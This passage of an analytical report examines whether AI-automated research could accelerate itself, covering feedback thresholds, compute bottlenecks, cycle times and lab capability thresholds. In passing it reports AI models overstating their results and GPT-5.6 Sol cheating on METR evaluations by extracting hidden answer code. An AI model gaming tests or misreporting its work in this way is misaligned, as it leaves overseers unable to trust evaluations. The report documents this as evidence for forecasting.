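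Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in a contest where combining known techniques was enough, but its method in InnovationEval brought no improvement. Feedback cannot fully explain the difference, because InnovationEval also had numerical scores. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to inventiveness alone.

Newer models have improved most at running experiments, tuning and choosing what to test next. The clearest comparison within one model line comes from the language-model contest, where Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap and Opus 5 closed 54% in about the same time. There is no similar trend to measure yet for open-ended judgement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more questions and with Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models still abandon good hypotheses early, their judgement has not improved along with their tuning.

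## How strong feedback must be for progress to accelerate

AI agents that tune training methods and choose experiments make research faster, but research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Without extra people or computing power, progress accelerates only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty. Several recent models describe this threshold but lead to different conclusions about how close AI research is to it.

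### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, a reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = χ*a*/σ

Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply a system completes a fixed set of research tasks. A rise of 0.01 means the tasks cost about 1% less. The recursive gain, *a*, is how much a rise in capability could increase research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment. The term σ is how fast productivity falls as further progress gets harder.

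Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 2.5, σ is 2, and research tasks become 1% cheaper. This could raise productivity by 2.5%, while the harder problems ahead lower it by 2%. If the lab realizes only half of the benefit, productivity gains 1.25%. The reproduction number is then 1.25/2, or 0.625, and progress slows. If the lab realizes 90%, productivity gains 2.25%, the reproduction number is 1.125, and progress speeds up. The AI may be equally capable in both cases, but the lab is better at checking and using its results in the second.

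The reproduction number differs from *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, but both cross 1 at the same point if outside inputs stay constant and delays are negligible. If one cycle raises capability by 0.1, the next cycle of the same length raises it by 0.093 when *r* is about 0.93 and by 0.103 when *r* is about 1.03.

### Fast progress and slow amplification

A lab that doubles its staff and computing power may double its speed. In Burtsev's basic model, this leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because the lab benefits from its improvements twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. The total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth in these inputs can make progress fast, and even accelerate it, with a reproduction number below 1.

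*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. That implies about 1.2 years' worth of progress without the assistance. But the estimate does not show whether progress would have accelerated if staff and computing power had stayed constant. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful.

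A lab's reproduction number could also rise above 1 without anyone noticing. Suppose the number is 1.125, the lab's capability rises by 0.5 a year, and an improvement takes six months to increase research productivity. If a lucky discovery puts the lab slightly ahead of its expected path, Burtsev's equations imply that this lead grows by about 8% a year. The lead would take almost nine years to double, so ordinary variation in progress could easily hide the change. With a reproduction number of 0.625, the same lead would shrink by about a quarter each year.

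More research makes the lead grow faster, but the six-month delay limits how fast it can grow. At a reproduction number of 1.125, the lead would take about three years to double, however much research the lab did. Shortening the delay to three months would halve that time.

### How rising difficulty ends amplification

In the second example, σ has to rise only from 2 to 2.25 for the reproduction number to fall back to 1. Burtsev explores this effect in scenarios where capability runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research approach. As capability rises, χ increases from 0.5 towards 1, but σ grows without bound as capability approaches 1.

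The table shows how long it takes to reach 0.5, which represents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 0.8, which represents superintelligence. The reproduction numbers come from Burtsev's formula.

| *a* | Starting reproduction number | Peak | Capability where it falls below 1 | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never above 1 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
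| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | Never above 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.28 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, feedback never reaches the threshold but still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third row, amplification ends well before AGI, but the capability gained during it remains, and AGI arrives in about half the time.

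Burtsev set the 24-year baseline using expert surveys. No direct estimates of the feedback values exist, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of growth, and the resulting dates are not forecasts. A new research approach could also raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification.

A group of labs can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so the gains can keep growing as the labs build on each other's improvements.

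### Estimates for current AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a closely related condition and put numbers into it. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration with no growth in computing power or human labour, requires

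return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' benchmark results on a common scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on this index.

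For progress to keep its pace without more staff or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, as growing inputs did before, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, it would amount to only about 9% per point, and the product of the three elasticities would be 0.56.

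Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the true product may be even lower. But the product depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and they cite estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table recalculates the product for three growth rates, with research inputs still tripling each year. The twofold productivity gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

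| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Product, twofold productivity | Product, fourfold productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the fastest growth and the larger productivity gain, AI research would already be above the threshold. The 9% figure is also an average over all 16 points. If the whole productivity gain had come from the latest eight, the recent response would be about 18% per point, above the 15% requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and identify the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

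A product above 1 may not last, because AI could speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's training cost, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it by 49.5%. No improvement to that process can cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

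They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, because they are enough to keep the research loop going. An AI might then become much better at speeding up training without improving as much at work where results are hard to check.

### Full automation and the wider economy

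In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model what happens if AI takes over much more research. The model has two kinds of feedback. Advances in one research sector raise productivity in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

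Researchers record the strength of each sector's effect on every other in a matrix, a table of numbers. They then calculate the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network. The condition for progress to accelerate is that this value exceeds 1. In the two-lab example, the eigenvalue is the combined number, 1.1.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, a point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 for feedback from partial automation, which holds computing power constant and excludes any contribution from the wider economy. Feedback could be too weak to accelerate progress now but strong enough after full automation.

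Cunningham and colleagues warn that bottlenecks in labour, data or computing power could weaken the feedback as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Research agents' weak results on open-ended questions are a reason not to take that speed for granted.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, qualitative estimates of the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration after automation. The estimates are about 50% for software improvement alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops have higher odds but depend on physical production, which may respond more slowly than software.

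### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Even if AI supplied unlimited research labour, a lab would still need computing power to run experiments. Extra researchers could reduce that need by designing better or smaller experiments, which would make labour and computing power substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a large experiment, the two are complements, and a shortage of computing power limits what extra researchers can achieve.

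*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage change in a lab's computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements.

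The two specifications gave opposite answers. The first uses total research computing and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power. The second uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing became cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and computing power are perfect complements.

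If labour and computing power are substitutes, progress can become explosive as long as the growth in AI labour outweighs the rising difficulty of research. If they are complements, fixed computing power caps research effort. Explosive growth then requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next so much easier to find that human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

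The data are too weak to decide between the two specifications. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab spent one-third as much on it as on training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The elasticity estimates could change if this ratio varied, though a different constant ratio would not affect them. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits almost perfectly.

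Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as human experts on TasteVal's research tasks, which is some evidence that better choices can substitute for computing power. The result does not show that better choices could replace experiments on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

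### The time each cycle takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that many models reach a singularity too easily because they treat feedback as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to develop and deploy an improvement before that improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose capability starts at 1, and each six-month cycle adds the square of its current level. Over the first five cycles, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is faster than exponential growth because the percentage increase keeps rising, but capability is still finite at every date. In the equivalent continuous equation, capability reaches infinity after six months.

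If every cycle takes at least some minimum time and adds a finite amount of capability, only finitely many cycles can happen before any date, so capability stays finite. A singularity therefore requires cycle times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into four years. Cycle times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

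Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A system can rewrite its harness in seconds, but its fixed model limits the gains. Better pre-training takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. If capability doubles each cycle and the cycle shortens from two years to a minimum of three months, growth accelerates until it reaches 16-fold a year. It then stays exponential at that rate until some other limit slows it.

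A minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth but permits long periods of extremely fast growth. In Ord's account, the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which reaches a singularity after six years, would have to stop describing reality before then. Progress could still be dangerously fast without self-sustaining acceleration, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

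Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on how feedback and generation times behave later. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but only over the range researchers have measured. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

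### What the models assume about capability

Some of these models begin after AI has passed a capability threshold. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can perfectly replace human researchers, and the simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that software research is fully automated. Their results therefore cannot show how capable an AI must be to reach that stage. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure capability on a continuous scale and ask how much each additional point helps research.

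*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises models that combine all research labour into one quantity. In such models, enough first-year students could do better research than one outstanding scientist, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks an AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

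The tasks AI cannot do limit the value of extra copies. If tasks can substitute for each other as much as Tadepalli assumes, unlimited copies of an AI that can do a quarter of research tasks could at most roughly double total research output. The limit rises to about six times at half the tasks and more than 360 times at 90%. But capability alone is not enough, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks as AI takes them over.

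Acceleration can continue only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), where the threshold for each is 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Efficiency was the weaker factor in 80% of the simulations, but the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

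In Tadepalli's model, the long-run outcome depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks, so acceleration does not require reaching a particular level of capability. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion using the reproduction number. When σ is 2, an AI with an *a* of 2.5 stays below the threshold if only half its potential gain survives testing and deployment. A less useful AI, with an *a* of 2.3, passes the threshold if 90% survives, because its reproduction number is then 1.035.

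Capability can still affect every part of Burtsev's formula. A model that chooses better experiments could raise *a*, and one that reports its results accurately could raise χ because people would have less to check. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated their results in InnovationEval, which is a reason to expect χ to be low for that kind of work. Better models may also raise σ by using up the easier improvements. The delay before an improvement helps with further research may change too, because agents can shorten some steps but larger models may take longer to train.

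If χ rose sharply once models could judge their own experiments, a lab might cross that capability threshold and the feedback threshold at about the same time. Another lab using the same model could remain below the feedback threshold because its tests were slower, it had fewer chips for experiments or its research problem was harder.

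## Using the evidence in forecasts of automated AI research

More capable AI speeds up research only if its help with individual tasks shortens the whole process of building the next system. An AI that designs excellent experiments adds little if nobody can check the results in time. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both what models can do and how much each gain speeds up the whole process.

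### From capability to feedback

Suppose research has five stages: choosing an idea, coding it, running the experiment, judging the result and building the finding into the next model. If each stage passes on a fixed share of the gain that reaches it, the product of the five shares is χ, the surviving fraction in Burtsev's reproduction number, χ*a*/σ. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, *a* = 2.5 and σ = 2, so the reproduction number is 1.25χ.

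| Share passed on at each stage | Gain that survives | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.97 |
| 96% | 82% | 1.02 |
| 99% | 95% | 1.19 |
| 90% at four stages, 20% at one | 13% | 0.16 |

Raising every stage from 90% to 96% takes this lab from well below the feedback threshold to just above it. In the last row, the one weak stage would limit the reproduction number to 0.25 even if the other four stages were perfect. The average of the five stages, 76%, is misleading because five stages at 76% would preserve 25% of the gain, almost twice the true figure.

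The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, so that each loses the same share of its input regardless of what earlier stages removed. But the losses may be related. If each of the five stages alone would lose 10% of the original gain, the total loss depends on how much those losses overlap. When all five lose the same 10%, perhaps because one kind of idea is hard to code, test and judge, 90% of the gain survives and the reproduction number is 1.125. Only half survives if each stage loses a different 10%, which lowers the number to 0.625. The same measurements of the separate stages are therefore consistent with feedback above or below the threshold.

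The shares can also change with the volume of work. Burtsev points out that human review, experimental capacity and secure computing can become bottlenecks as output rises. If reviewers can check 100 results a week and AI starts producing 300, at least two-thirds will go unchecked. But a stage such as review can pass on most of the gain without being automated, as long as the people doing it keep up.

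### Which findings carry over

Whether an older model's failure predicts failure in newer models depends on what caused it. GPT-3.5 damaged its own harness because it edited code badly, but GPT-5.6 Sol later improved its harness under looser supervision. GPT-3.5's failure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the next generation of agents will be unable to do. Newer models can still fail, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it damaged its harness.

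Failures caused by missing information are more likely to persist. Gains from revision at fixed rates level off however capable the model is, and a model retrained on its own unselected output still loses information about the original data. These results help predict where a loop will stall without outside feedback, but they give no reason to expect a stall in research, where agents get new information from experiments.

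A self-improvement loop may start to produce gains that do not compound. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a positive "recursive gain" as one in which a system helps produce a successor that is better at making further improvements, either by making a comparable improvement with less work or by making a larger one with the same resources. The paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

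Suppose a system uses 1,000 GPU-hours of experiments to cut training costs by 10%. If its successor can make the next 10% cut in 800 hours, the recursive gain is positive. If the system after that needs 900 hours, the gain has turned negative. Most self-improvement experiments test whether the successor is better at its tasks, but not whether it is better at improving itself.

Fast progress does not settle the question either, because extra people and computing power can produce it. *From Grind to Grasp* cites evidence from other industries that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen.

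Results on automatically scored tasks support forecasts about similar tasks, such as making existing models run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and less with designing new model architectures, where it takes many. Some of the easily checked tasks also leave little room for improvement. For example, if low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can't make it more than twice as fast.

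Contests on small models raise a further problem, because some improvements in algorithms pay off only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until *T* grows. A lab with automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips could then keep improving its algorithms without getting much better models.

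Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with many other kinds of work. That is a reason to include the possibility in a forecast, but success on scored tasks is not evidence that such a discovery has occurred.

### Sudden or gradual change

A single weak stage is the best reason to expect a sudden change. If four stages each pass on 96% of a gain and the fifth passes on 20%, the reproduction number is 0.21. A new model that raises the fifth stage to 96% would raise the reproduction number almost fivefold, to 1.02. Earlier improvements in the other four stages would have had little visible effect, so the trend in research speed would have shown little sign of the jump.

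Current agents fit this pattern fairly well. They tune known methods and choose experiments effectively, but their open-ended research has failed expert review. If judgement is the main missing ability, a model that acquired it could gain the full value of its other abilities all at once. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology projects, where errors compound across steps. It hypothesises that a qualitative shift is most likely once each step's success rate passes a relatively high level.

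Labs could also put such a model to work quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

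One reason to expect gradual change is that a stage of research contains many separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty, from monitoring training runs to deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Its compilers split a task whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. If they are right about the timing, the share of each gain that survives will rise in many small steps. People also already do the tasks AI is weakest at, so an AI that takes over those tasks replaces work that was already getting done, though possibly slowly.

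Crossing the feedback threshold would not cause a sudden jump, because a small lead grows very slowly when the reproduction number is just above 1. A shortage of computing power can slow progress further. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. A shortage delays superintelligence if the supply when AGI arrives is twice what AGI needs, but not if it is eight times what AGI needs. However, Burtsev assumed that computing power grows by about a quarter each year, far more slowly than it has grown recently.

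Local opposition may matter too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

AI research as a whole seems more likely to change gradually than suddenly, because people can handle the stages where AI is weak. The evidence includes only a few open-ended projects, so it can't rule out a sudden change. The forecast also depends heavily on whether research judgement is one general ability or several separate ones. If a new model suddenly passed expert review in several unrelated areas, that would be evidence for a single ability and would support a faster forecast.

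### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. Under version 2, published in April 2025, a model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence for this could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

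Neither marks the point at which gains begin to compound. A lab could work five times as fast as in 2024 because it had more chips and better assistants, even if each round of improvement added less than the last. Another lab's reproduction number could pass 1 well before its research became five times as fast. A judgement that a model is below Critical is therefore weak evidence about whether gains have begun to compound.

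In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold. It based this judgment partly on five new tests. In one, models had to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The others covered low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model, post-training small models, and data-science competitions.

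Sol did better than GPT-5.5 at debugging and at both kinds of training. But on the post-training test, the models often relied on a narrow set of strategies. With more reasoning effort, they sometimes tailored their work too closely to the test, which lowered their scores. OpenAI notes that success with a small training run does not show that a model can plan and operate one at the scale of OpenAI's leading models.

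METR agreed that Sol was below Critical and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's main measurement is normally a model's time horizon, which is how long software tasks can get, in hours of skilled human work, before the model fails half of them. This measurement was of little use for Sol because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

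| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI reviewed the assessment before publication. METR understood the review to cover confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

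A later model, GPT-6 Astra, also fell short of High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a debugging score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was clearly better than Sol's score but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The card includes no METR judgement on Astra's self-improvement ability.

Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, where it found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software without human guidance. A model can therefore pass the highest threshold in one technical field and still be below the lower threshold for AI research. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might reveal more ability.

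### How earlier forecasts did

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. The forecasts were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and on simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual after correction). They were close on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual best score). They were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering and is the closest of these benchmarks to AI research.

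Correcting every forecast by moving it earlier would be a mistake. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a median chance of 8% that growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median of 20%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

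The 2025 results give little reason to change these estimates, because the largest error was on a cybersecurity test and the forecast for research engineering was about right. Benchmark scores can also rise quickly without research judgement improving at the same rate. The two predictions concern different events, since an AI could build its successor on its own without speeding up progress, and progress could accelerate while people still did part of the work.

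Forecasts are easier to score when they cover more than one level of difficulty. In each of five categories, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs a task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year with a harder one that it had about a 20% chance of doing. If the probabilities are right, AI should on average complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. For AI research, the easier task might be winning a training contest, and the harder one might be getting a paper on an open question accepted by expert reviewers. Success on only the easier task would be evidence of better tuning, but not of better judgement.

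### Measurements that would change a forecast

Epoch AI modelled its task list on O\*NET, a database of American jobs whose entry for computer researchers is too broad to track automation. Each task on the list has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings would show which parts of research AI was taking over. Surveys could also measure how much researchers say AI helps with each task, and labs could sort their internal usage records by task.

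The first ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might do research differently from humans. The average rating could also rise while one essential task stayed near zero, as in the five-stage example. The lowest ratings on essential tasks are therefore more informative than the average. A low rating matters less if people can do the task quickly enough.

Companies hold most of the other useful data. METR's researchers say that companies released more in 2026 but could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs, what share of technical advances AI produced, and how labs divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. Figures for the training compute of models released since 2024 would help estimate the growth in efficiency.

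The division of spending would provide a rough check on how close a lab is to self-sustaining acceleration. If a lab spends its money efficiently, Cunningham and colleagues show that

response of research effort to capability = γ × share of research spending on running AI

γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the existing one. Older studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3 per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration requires a response of about 0.15, so running AI would have to account for about half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, although they have almost no data on it. The estimate of γ also needs updating, because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

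OpenAI's 100-fold increase is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the company's research compute it represents. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of that compute.

Labs could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, a shortage of computing power would limit automated researchers. Such a survey would be less reliable than an experiment but much cheaper.

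Measurements from a single lab can miss feedback between labs. Burtsev compares three invented research networks. In one, labs share improvements freely but put in 20% less research effort than the baseline, and the first lab reaches superintelligence in 12.6 years. This takes 16.5 years where labs work at the baseline rate and share little, and 13.4 years in a third network with 20% more effort but weaker sharing and longer delays. These figures are not forecasts, but they are a reason to track how methods spread between labs.

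| Measurement | Reason to expect faster acceleration | Reason to expect slower acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Successive models attempt the same improvement task with equal resources | Each makes a larger improvement than the last | Improvements shrink after the first model |
| Expert review of agents' open-ended research | Reviewers accept work in several areas | Newer models fail for the same reasons |
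| Share of useful AI results that reach the next model | It holds steady as output grows | It falls because checking cannot keep up |
| Time before an improvement helps further research | It shrinks from months to weeks | Training and testing keep it at months |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency with research inputs held constant | Growth speeds up | Growth slows down |
| Lowest ratings among essential research tasks | They rise along with the average | They stay low while the average rises |
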